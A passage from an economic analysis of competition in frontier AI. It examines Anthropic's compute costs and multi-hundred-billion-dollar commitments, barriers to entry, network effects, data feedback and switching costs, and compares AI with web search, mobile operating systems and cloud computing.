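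Timing explains part of the drop from 201% to 55%, so not all of it is evidence of economies of scale. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, machines it had already ordered earned more. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* puts compute cost at $5.6 billion for the second quarter, or 48% of revenue, which implies a share of about 71% in the first quarter. The prospectus warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

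Anthropic also disclosed that customer demand consistently exceeded its available compute. It fills the gap with short-term rentals, which usually cost more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links about $5 billion of these rentals to the third-quarter loss. A natural monopolist should be able to serve one more customer more cheaply than anyone else. A leader paying a premium for its last chips can't, and a competitor with idle machines could serve that customer for less.

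The fixed cost in AI also recurs, because a developer must train a new model every generation. An entrant therefore faces costs similar to the leader's, whereas a new railway has to match track its rival has already laid. xAI's Grok-2 reached the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can contest the market. They also think rising costs played an important role in the 2024 deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google took over much of the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

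Anthropic's research compute rose about fivefold in a year while its revenue rose fourteenfold. Fixed cost grew more slowly than the market, and fell from over 100% of revenue to about 36%. One exceptional year for one company can't settle whether Sutton's prediction holds, but it counts against the idea that fixed cost always keeps pace with market size.

The Cournot formula gives fewer firms for the real market than for the example. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $28.7 billion in the first half of 2026. With F at $5.93 billion, that revenue supports two firms. A third would break even only if Google and everyone else together sold about $25 billion of AI services in those six months. At least four companies train frontier models, so some must be relying on differences between products, profits from other businesses or revenue they expect later.

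### Reconciling the commitments

Future fixed costs are much larger. Anthropic has promised to buy or lease computing capacity for many years, and published totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* traces the lowest figure to a Reuters report on a confidential draft, and notes that the public filing in October left the total blank. Journalists then added up the contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) report that Anthropic filled in its own total in November.

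| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September | Spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, October | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October | All the deals named in the filing, including caps and estimates |
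| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Commitments through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | Purchases and leases, mostly for computing |

Anthropic's own total is higher than the journalists' even though it covers fewer kinds of deal. The Tom's Hardware sum includes at least $145 billion for Google-designed chips and AMD hardware that have no fixed dollar commitment. Without those, the named deals come to $637 billion. Mint reports $150–175 billion of such arrangements on top of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total. The other $264 billion in Anthropic's total must come from contracts that the first filing didn't describe or that Anthropic signed later. The named deals end by 2036, so contracts that run to 2045 probably account for some of it.

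UA.News, relaying Fortune, says the $417 billion of contracts existed at the end of 2025, but that date looks wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchases were about $55 billion then and rose to $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. Those figures exclude equipment leases, but adding $161 billion of leases from the chip designer Broadcom still leaves the 2025 total far below $417 billion.

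Some of the commitments are also easier to cancel than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totalling about $269 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of computing, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

The amounts due soonest are the best evidence of whether Anthropic can cover its costs. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, against a revenue run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. Another figure in the same amendment, $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, averages about $106 billion a year. If compute again took 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of about $193 billion a year to cover that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly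 strong* likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. They can leave at any time, and about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand falls short, Anthropic will have more chips than it needs and will gain from running them at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. That prospect should discourage entrants, who would have to sell into a glut. The glut would also push the established firms back towards Bertrand competition while they still had hundreds of billions of dollars to pay.

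### Chips, capital and staff

An entrant with enough money still has to get chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an early-2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That share excludes chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, both of which Anthropic uses alongside Nvidia's and AMD's. Using four kinds of chip reduces Anthropic's dependence on any one supplier, but it had to write its own software to divide work among them. A small developer would have to recover the same engineering cost from far fewer sales.

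Contracts that reserve computing capacity for years leave less for newcomers. But owning chips doesn't guarantee customers. Musk founded xAI to compete with the other laboratories, and his company SpaceX is now renting capacity to one of them.

Investors will fund an expensive project if they expect it to be profitable, so high capital needs don't keep a firm out unless lenders can't judge its prospects or don't trust them. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, before its share sale. Its contract with Broadcom lets it cover some lease payments with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to UA.News, the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic doesn't meet revenue conditions. A company that falls behind therefore pays more to borrow when it needs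 more capital.

Competition between chip suppliers, by contrast, favours a wider range of developers. In a $63 billion deal to finance equipment for Anthropic, Broadcom agreed to cover up to $43 billion of lenders' losses. The analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom has to offer such terms to compete with Nvidia, which supports some of its large customers. Suppliers that want more buyers for their chips have a reason to help other developers borrow too, but Anthropic has billions of dollars in monthly sales, so this deal doesn't show that smaller developers would get similar guarantees.

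Skilled researchers are scarce because it takes years to learn how to build a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek argue that entrants must hire from the leaders and pay a premium, since researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of compute and good colleagues. But researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal.

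Staff are probably a smaller financial barrier than chips. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee over the past year was $6.6 million, which implies about 5,300 employees. If they cost $1 million each on average, the total would be $5.3 billion a year, less than a third of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026. A newcomer would mainly need the few dozen or few hundred people who know how to run the largest training projects, and money may not be enough to attract them.

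### Cheaper followers

DeepSeek is the best counterexample to the argument that high costs favour a few large developers. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gave the cost of the final training run as about $5.6 million, while Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4. If a competitive model cost so little, F would be too small to keep anyone out. Other Chinese developers were also close to the frontier by then. Korinek and Vipra name 01 AI, Zhipu AI and Qwen among those ranked just behind the top four in November 2024.

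The $5.6 million figure assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and left out earlier research and experiments. Korinek and Vipra note that most estimates of training costs also ignore the trial runs that led to a workable design. Anthropic's six-month figure of $5.93 billion includes such work, as well as its own staff's use of Claude, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A company repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would need far more than $5.6 million.

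A follower still saves money, because it can copy methods that others have shown to work. It can also use distillation, as Stanford researchers did early on when they trained a small model, Alpaca, on ChatGPT's outputs. Vipra and Korinek cite later research that found such imitations handled ordinary questions well but lacked the original's breadth and depth. Developers evidently still think the method is worth paying for. Mint says the customers who broke Anthropic's rules probably include other laboratories training on Claude's answers.

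Low-cost followers could make the market as a whole less concentrated while leaving fewer firms at the frontier. Suppose buyers spend $200 billion a year, including $50 billion on older or weaker models. If each follower has a fixed cost of $500 million, that $50 billion supports ten followers under the Cournot formula. The remaining $150 billion supports only three frontier developers with fixed costs of $10 billion each, compared with four when they had the full $200 billion. Vipra and Korinek predicted a similar split in 2023, with a few producers of the most capable models and intense competition among producers of less capable ones.

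If followers took $120 billion of the spending, only two frontier developers could cover their costs. The leaders could avoid this by cutting their research budgets to fit the smaller market, but each would have to trust the others not to pull ahead.

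## Testing for network effects, data feedback and lock-in among customers

Even if costs leave room for several frontier developers, customers could give nearly all their business to one of them. With a network effect, new customers would choose the most popular product over an equally good rival. With strong data feedback, the most-used product would improve faster than the others. With lock-in, customers would stay even when a rival offered a better or cheaper product.

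### How a network effect tips a market

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the theory of network effects in their 1985 paper "Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility". A telephone has a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is another person to call. A computer has an indirect one, because more owners attract more programmers, whose software makes the computer more useful. The advantage of size disappears if the products are compatible. When customers of two telephone companies can call each other, nobody loses by joining the smaller one. Katz and Shapiro therefore expected firms with large networks to oppose compatibility and firms with small networks to favour it.

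In "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed that chance can determine the winner. Suppose companies choose between two agent platforms one at a time, in random order. Half prefer platform A by $10 a month, and the other half prefer platform B by the same amount. Each existing customer makes a platform worth $1 a month more to the next customer.

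At first, every company chooses the platform it prefers. But once A is 11 customers ahead, its larger network is worth $11, so from then on even companies that prefer B choose A. On average, one of the two platforms gains an 11-customer lead after 121 companies have chosen.

An early lead is valuable in such a market. If A starts with five customers and B with none, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. Higher quality helps less than one might expect. If neither has a head start but A is worth $2 more to every customer, A still loses 41% of the time.

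The result depends on the network effect continuing to grow as more customers join. If customers beyond the eighth added nothing, the larger network would be worth at most $8 more, which isn't enough to overcome a $10 preference, so both platforms would survive.

### Whether chatbots and agent platforms have network effects

Chatbots have little direct network effect. Someone who asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter gains nothing if a neighbour uses ChatGPT too, and the recipient can read the letter without it. Colleagues may gain from sharing projects and instructions in one workspace, which makes a company more likely to settle on one chatbot but doesn't affect what other companies choose. Google's Gemini started later than ChatGPT, yet Emarketer's forecast puts its American users at three-quarters of ChatGPT's. Google could promote Gemini through its other products, but that would have been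 much less effective if people needed to use the same chatbot as their friends.

Indirect network effects are more plausible. Models are more useful at work when they have connectors, which let them do things like read a calendar or search a database. If programmers wrote connectors only for the most popular model, its popularity would make it more useful. But in November 2024 Anthropic published an open standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A connector written to the standard can work with any of their models. This fits Katz and Shapiro's prediction, since Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI when it proposed the standard.

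Agent platforms might prove harder to replace. An agent works in steps, such as reading a file and then calling a tool, and the platform controls when each step runs, what each agent can access and what happens if a step fails. In August 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 169 organisations with at least 100 employees about these platforms. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 52 of the 75 organisations using OpenAI's platform (69%) called it their primary one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (38%). Among all organisations that named a primary platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

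With samples this small, chance alone could move the 69% by about 10 points and the 38% by about 14. The respondents were also volunteers, and many came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Microsoft led the survey in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies are unlikely to have rebuilt their systems that often, so most of this movement probably comes from changes in who answered.

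Even if the 69% figure is accurate, it is better evidence of a switching cost than of a network effect. A company that builds its agents on OpenAI's platform has more to rewrite if it leaves. A network effect would also require other firms to write more or better tools for the platform because so many companies use it, and Marshall reports no data on that.

Many buyers also seem to want the freedom to use other models and tools. A third expected to combine a model provider's orchestration software with outside software by the end of 2026, while 26% expected to use a provider's managed service. Buyers' most common concern about leaving control to a provider was inflexibility across models and tools, which 28% chose. Another 16% chose lock-in.

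### Learning from all users and learning about one user

Data feedback can work even if customers never interact. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two kinds of learning from customer data. In across-user learning, a firm uses everyone's data to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps does with traffic predictions. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the person using it, as when a smart thermostat learns one household's preferences. Training a coding agent on many customers' past sessions is across-user learning, while having a chatbot remember one person's projects is within-user learning.

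In their model, two firms set prices in each period, and the one with the better offer wins every customer. A product is worth s + f(N), where s is its value without any usage data and f(N) is the value the firm has added by learning from N periods of sales. Learning stops at some maximum.

Suppose an incumbent's s is $10 and it has already learned all it can from usage data, which adds $4. An entrant has a better model, with an s of $11, but no usage data. In each period in which it sells, the entrant learns enough to add $1, up to the same $4 maximum. If the incumbent sells at cost, the entrant has to sell below cost to make up the difference in value and win customers.

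| Period | Value of incumbent's product | Value of entrant's product | Entrant's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $11 | –$3 |
| 2 | $14 | $12 | –$2 |
| 3 | $14 | $13 | –$1 |
| 4 | $14 | $14 | $0 |
| 5 and later | $14 | $15 | $1 each period |

If the entrant values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, its early losses are worth $5.61 and its later profits $6.56, so it takes over the market. If it values next period's dollar at 80 cents, the losses outweigh the profits and the incumbent keeps the market. A data advantage therefore protects a leader best against rivals that lack patience or capital. The protection also depends on how much usage data can improve the product. If the data could add only $1 of value, the entrant's product would match the incumbent's from the first day.

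Hagiu and Wright find that the condition for winning is the same for across-user and within-user learning, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. With within-user learning, customers know that leaving will become harder, so they would benefit if the losing firm stayed competitive. The winner has to compensate them with a lower price.

Neither learning from a customer's own data nor learning from other customers' data is enough by itself to make customers care what other people choose. They do care if the product improves while they are using it, or if both kinds of learning operate together. Someone whose assistant has learned her habits will find it hard to leave, so she wants to start with the assistant that other people's data will improve most. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine benefits in this way, although switching to Bing is free. AI assistants could meet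 both conditions.

In the basic across-user model, a firm that wins one period wins all the later ones. In frontier AI, however, the lead has changed hands several times, probably because new models raise s by more than the leader's data advantage is worth.

### How much usage data is worth

A developer soon learns little from more data on common questions. Suppose it shows users two styles of answer and counts how many prefer each. About 10,000 comparisons are enough to measure the preference to within one percentage point, and about a million to within a tenth of a point. A developer with 10 million conversations a day can collect either number almost as easily as one with 100 million. The larger developer's advantage is in finding rare problems. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, the larger developer has about ten examples a day and the smaller one has about one.

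In speech recognition, the gains from more customer data seem to have run out. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), which draws on Hagiu and Wright's research, explains that better AI and public datasets reduced the need for customer data until most of its value disappeared. Ordinary network effects tend to last longer, because one more person to call or trade with is useful even when there are already many. Oxera adds that people often exaggerate lock-in because they treat data-enabled learning as a standard network effect. This is a reason for caution about Morningstar's view that data feedback will help the leading laboratories earn good returns.

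Usage data can be valuable in coding. In September 2025 Cursor said it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accepted. In the company's own comparison, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Completion is an unusually favourable case because a single keystroke shows whether the programmer liked the suggestion. When an agent works for an hour, its user may accept code that fails a month later. A developer can also train an agent on coding tasks without any customers, by using a test suite to check its code.

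The Cursor example also shows that the data may go to whoever runs the application. The laboratories that sell models to Cursor don't necessarily see which suggestions programmers accept. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to sell their own coding agents.

Customers' contracts also limit data feedback. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in their standard terms not to train on business customers' data by default. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so its sales can grow much faster than its supply of training data from customers.

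Memory is the clearest example of within-user learning in chatbots. After a year of use, a chatbot may have stored details about a person's job, family and preferred writing style that a new chatbot would have to learn again. But much of this is plain text that the user can copy. When Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, it also offered a way to import memories from other chatbots. Memory probably locks in consumers more than businesses, because companies keep most of the information an assistant needs in their own files, which any model can read through a connector.

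### What it takes to change supplier

Switching models makes sense for a customer when the expected gain is larger than the cost of moving. Redirecting software to another model's API may take minutes, but the customer must also rewrite its instructions to the model, test the results and repeat security checks. Suppose this costs $300,000 and a rival would do the same work for 20% less. A company that spends $2 million a year would save $400,000 annually and recover the cost in nine months, while one that spends $50,000 a year would need 30 years.

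In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied switching between models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Switching there takes almost no technical work because the models share one standard interface. Fradkin collected daily figures for 249 models between January and April 2025 and examined how demand for existing models changed after three releases.

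Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and use of rivals such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek did not obviously fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook all the models in its comparison group without visibly reducing demand for any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious effect on others, though it was free at first and had a usage limit for each developer. In all three cases, the initial jump in use levelled off within a few weeks.

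Fradkin concludes that models differ in ways that matter to customers besides overall quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its reasoning mode, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Since OpenRouter's users could have switched easily, they probably valued something the benchmark didn't measure, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude.

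Use of rival models did not visibly fall, but they could still have lost business, because total use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion over the period. If a model's use would have doubled but stayed flat after a competitor's release, the model lost a lot of business. The data also leave out ChatGPT, the developers' other apps and Cursor, and overrepresent programming and role-play.

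Fradkin also reports substantial multi-homing, based on the mix of models used in each of four popular apps. That mix shows that no single model suits everyone, but not that individual customers use several. The totals for Cline, a coding tool, would still show a mix if half its users always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini.

The a16z survey is better evidence because it covers whole companies. Among its 100 technology chiefs, 81% said their company used three or more model families, and that share had risen from 68% in less than a year, according to The Decoder. The investment a16z has in OpenAI gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the figure. A company with three contracts can still send nearly all its work to one developer, and Mert Demirer and co-authors find that most firms concentrate their use on one model. But the other contracts make it easier to switch developers,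 since the legal and security checks are already done.

The survey also found some inertia. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers had its Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 models in production, but only 46% of OpenAI's customers used its latest GPT-5.2 models. Many companies kept older models that "work well enough". They may have little reason to upgrade even if switching costs are low. A company whose software already sorts invoices correctly gains little from a smarter model, but it might still move the work to a much cheaper one.

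When a much better model appears, spending can move within days. Marshall reports that in the week of 7 September 2026, soon after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Large companies probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's users because they often buy through negotiated contracts or cloud providers.

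Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by only 47% in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals', though others attribute it to seasonal effects. If he is right, model quality determined where much of the new work went, even if customers did not move existing work.

### A few large accounts

The cost of switching matters least to the largest customers, who provide most of the revenue. The top 1% of customers in Ramp's data account for 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, called this "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track". The data omit large companies that use other payment providers, so the true concentration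 could be higher.

Anthropic's own figures are similarly lopsided. Sacra reports that 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. Together they spent $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each, and accounted for 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, at roughly $230 each. For the average large customer, a $300,000 migration would be worthwhile if it cut annual spending by 20%.

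Anthropic's five largest accounts averaged about $1.7 billion each over nine months. A company spending that much can afford a permanent team to keep a second supplier's model ready, and can threaten to leave to get a lower price. The Indian Express reports that the share of revenue from outside the top five rose from 64% in the first quarter to 79% in the third, although each of the five was spending more than ever. Anthropic is becoming less dependent on any one of them, but decisions by a few customers could still move billions of dollars.

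Many customers can leave at any time, but some large ones have signed contracts that commit them to spending a minimum amount over one or more years, according to The Indian Express.

Anthropic may be raising switching costs by selling customers more products. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's $100,000 customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. To leave Anthropic entirely, these customers would have to replace both, but they can still replace one at a time, which may be easier.

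### What 900% revenue retention measures

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% in its prospectus. The measure divides what a group of customers spends now by what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. Snowflake, a data-storage company, reported about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026).

Net revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spend $100. A year later, four have left, five still spend $100 and one spends $8,500. The group's spending has risen from $1,000 to $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers are gone. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) likewise warns that an average can differ greatly from the median, which is a particular concern when so few customers provide most of the revenue.

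Protos adds that Anthropic's calculation includes customers who paid as little as $1 in the same quarter of the previous year. A company that ran a small trial in 2025 and gave Claude Code to all its programmers in 2026 could have raised its spending a thousandfold. That increase shows that the trial went well, but is little evidence of how hard it would be for the company to leave. The calculation also excludes subscribers to the Pro and Max plans, so it can't show whether memory keeps individuals from cancelling.

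The figure is good evidence that existing customers drove Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times higher than a year earlier. If subscription revenue grew at the same rate as the rest, customers from the year before provided about three-quarters of that revenue. However, the measure covers only one supplier, so these customers may have increased their spending at OpenAI just as quickly.

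Evidence of lock-in would have to show customers staying after a rival offered a better deal for the same work. OnlyCFO quotes a figure from the prospectus that suggests many customers could leave: models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Models released before April therefore earned less than $3.4 billion, down from at least $4.7 billion in the first quarter.

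The fall in revenue from older models suggests that customers moved existing work to newer ones, although much of the spending on newer models was probably for new work, and Anthropic's own apps may have switched some users automatically. Moving to another company's model would take more effort but would require much of the same testing.

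## Comparing search, mobile platforms and cloud computing

AI models are improving so quickly that nobody can yet tell how loyal customers would be in a slower market. Older technology markets have had time to settle. One company dominates web search, two share mobile operating systems, and three sell most of the world's cloud computing. All three markets require heavy spending before the first sale, so fixed costs alone can't explain why they have different numbers of leading firms.

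### How Google kept its lead in search

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled nearly 90% of American queries in 2020, and 95% of those on mobile devices. Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), which set out remedies a year later, also describes how Google's contracts and its data reinforced each other.

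The contracts made Google the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Half of all American queries came through the places these contracts covered. Another 20% came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded.

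All these queries gave Google far more data than anyone else had. Google trains one of its ranking models on 13 months of searches and clicks. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into either engine in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. More data improved the results, especially for rare queries. Better results attracted users and advertisers, and the advertising revenue paid for the next round of default contracts.

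Mehta found that this feedback and people's tendency to keep the default were features of the search market, not products of Google's contracts. The contracts ensured that Google benefited most from the feedback. The case is therefore good evidence that data feedback strengthens a firm that already controls distribution, but weaker evidence that data feedback alone could create a monopoly.

Bing, Google's main rival, added AI chat before Google did, but *Market or Markets?* (2024) notes that the expected shift in market share did not seem to be happening.

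### Why people stay with Google

Switching search engines is free and takes a few clicks. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines why so few people do it, using a browser extension to track the searches of 2,354 recruited desktop users. At the start of the study, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and then helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing. They offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing when they had to choose again without payment. About 19% of everyone offered $10 therefore ended up choosing Bing, about 16 times the rate in the first group. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

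The researchers offered another group $10 to switch to Bing for two days and did not mention it to them again. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When asked why, 42% of people who had stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice of search engine.

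These frictions explain only part of Google's lead. In the researchers' model, removing all of them would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, so most people would still choose Google.

The same findings probably apply to consumer chatbots preinstalled on phones. They are less relevant to a company that spends $2 million a year on a model, because someone there has to approve the expense.

The study also casts doubt on the value of query data. Using Bing's logs, it estimates that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. The gain is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If Google has about 16 times as much data as Bing, as the court's figures imply, each doubling adds about a third of a percentage point.

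The court considered data much more important than that. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative, and they studied only desktop searches, whereas Google's data advantage is greatest on mobile. But they found that when they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, its market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been chance. If users barely react to such a bad ranking, a slight improvement is unlikely to attract many of them.

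Microsoft supplied the logs, and three of the five authors used to work at its research arm. A fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

### What the judge said about AI

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines but "may yet prove to be game changers". Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, though Google's total American queries had risen by 1.5–2% since it began showing AI summaries above its results.

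He also found the AI market "highly competitive", with developers constantly overtaking each other. Much of the supporting testimony came from Google's executives and its expert witness. Google wanted lighter remedies, so it had an incentive to make the competition look fierce, although an OpenAI executive agreed with Google's witnesses.

The usage figures at the hearing were less balanced. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, about 71% of the total for the six chatbots it counted, and Gemini received 140 million. By 2026, Emarketer expected Gemini to have three-quarters as many American users as ChatGPT. Emarketer's figure counts users, not queries, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's, but no rival has made a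 similar gain on Google in search for more than a decade.

The growth of AI also made Mehta more lenient. He barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts, including contracts for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. But he refused to make it sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement. He reasoned that a ban on payments could hurt phone makers and small browser companies, and that AI developers now had enough capital to compete for those placements. He said he was prepared to reconsider if competition didn't recover.

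The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google still did not have to hand over any data, because a technical committee was working out the terms. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data sharing.

In July, the Justice Department and the states asked the same court to consider the payment ban that Mehta had refused (Perlman, 2026, *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The states argue that without a ban, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google and the Justice Department jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'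 For Search Appeal*).

### Why money couldn't buy a third mobile platform

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and the first phone running Google's Android went on sale that autumn. People bought the phones with the most useful apps, and developers wrote apps for the phones with the most users. This network effect is much stronger than any in search or AI models.

Suppose adapting an app for another operating system costs $100,000, and the app earns one cent for every phone running that system. A system with 100 million phones brings in $1 million, so nearly every developer will write for it. A system with five million phones brings in $50,000, so the developer loses $50,000. A wealthy latecomer could cover the loss, but doing so for 100,000 apps would cost $5 billion, and it would have to pay again when the apps needed updating.

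Microsoft released Windows Phone in 2010 to good reviews, paid some developers to write apps for it, and agreed in 2013 to buy Nokia's phone business for about $7.2 billion. Windows Phone's share of the world's smartphones never got much beyond 3%, and in 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion. Amazon sold its own phone for about a year. Both companies had plenty of capital and good engineers, but their customers couldn't get some of the apps they already used.

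Two mobile platforms survived because they won different buyers before either became dominant. Apple designed and sold its own expensive phones, while Google let other manufacturers use Android without a licence fee, so Android spread to phones at every price. Once both platforms had hundreds of millions of users, developers could profit from writing almost any app for both, so neither had enough of an advantage in apps to draw away the other's customers.

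The arrangement has been stable since. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Apple's and Google's systems ran on 90–100% of British mobile devices. It gave both companies "strategic market status", which lets it impose rules on how they treat developers and users.

An AI developer faces far less than the $100,000 adaptation cost for most of its customers' software, because instructions in plain English work with any model and connectors now follow a shared standard. The analogy would be closer if agents depended on tools that ran on only one company's platform.

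### Cloud computing's three leaders

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage. According to Synergy Research Group, which sells market data, Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that the whole market was worth $167.7 billion that quarter, with about a third of that for AI.

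Amazon lost three points of market share over the previous year and Google gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. Estimates of market share vary by research firm. Synergy's numbers imply shares of 29% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google in the third quarter of 2025. Omdia estimated 32%, 22% and 11% for the same quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*.

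Cloud computing has an HHI of around 1,400, based on Synergy's latest market shares. This is below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market and about a third of the HHI for API spending in Menlo's data.

Google, the third-ranked cloud provider, is also very profitable. Qian, in *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*, gives third-quarter operating profits of $17.8 billion for Amazon's cloud business and $11.1 billion for Google's, with margins of 38.7% and 36.2%. Google's figures include its office software and sales of AI chip systems, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, Google's profit was more than 60% of Amazon's, so the cloud market is not winner-take-all.

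The cloud market may still serve customers poorly. In its final decision on cloud services in July 2025, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google 5–10%. Less than 1% of customers switched provider each year. This low rate doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns above their cost of capital, which competition should have prevented.

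One of the CMA's concerns was the fee that providers charge to transfer data out of their clouds. At five cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. A large company can afford to pay that once to leave. A company that splits its work between two clouds and moves the same amount every month would pay $600,000 a year. Transfer fees therefore discourage multi-homing more than leaving.

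The CMA also objected to Microsoft's licensing. Many companies run their software on Windows Server, and Microsoft charges them more for it if they use Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft can therefore use an older product to win cloud customers. A model's API has no real equivalent of the transfer fee, since a typical request is a few pages of text, but a company that sells both office software and AI could easily copy the licensing tactic.

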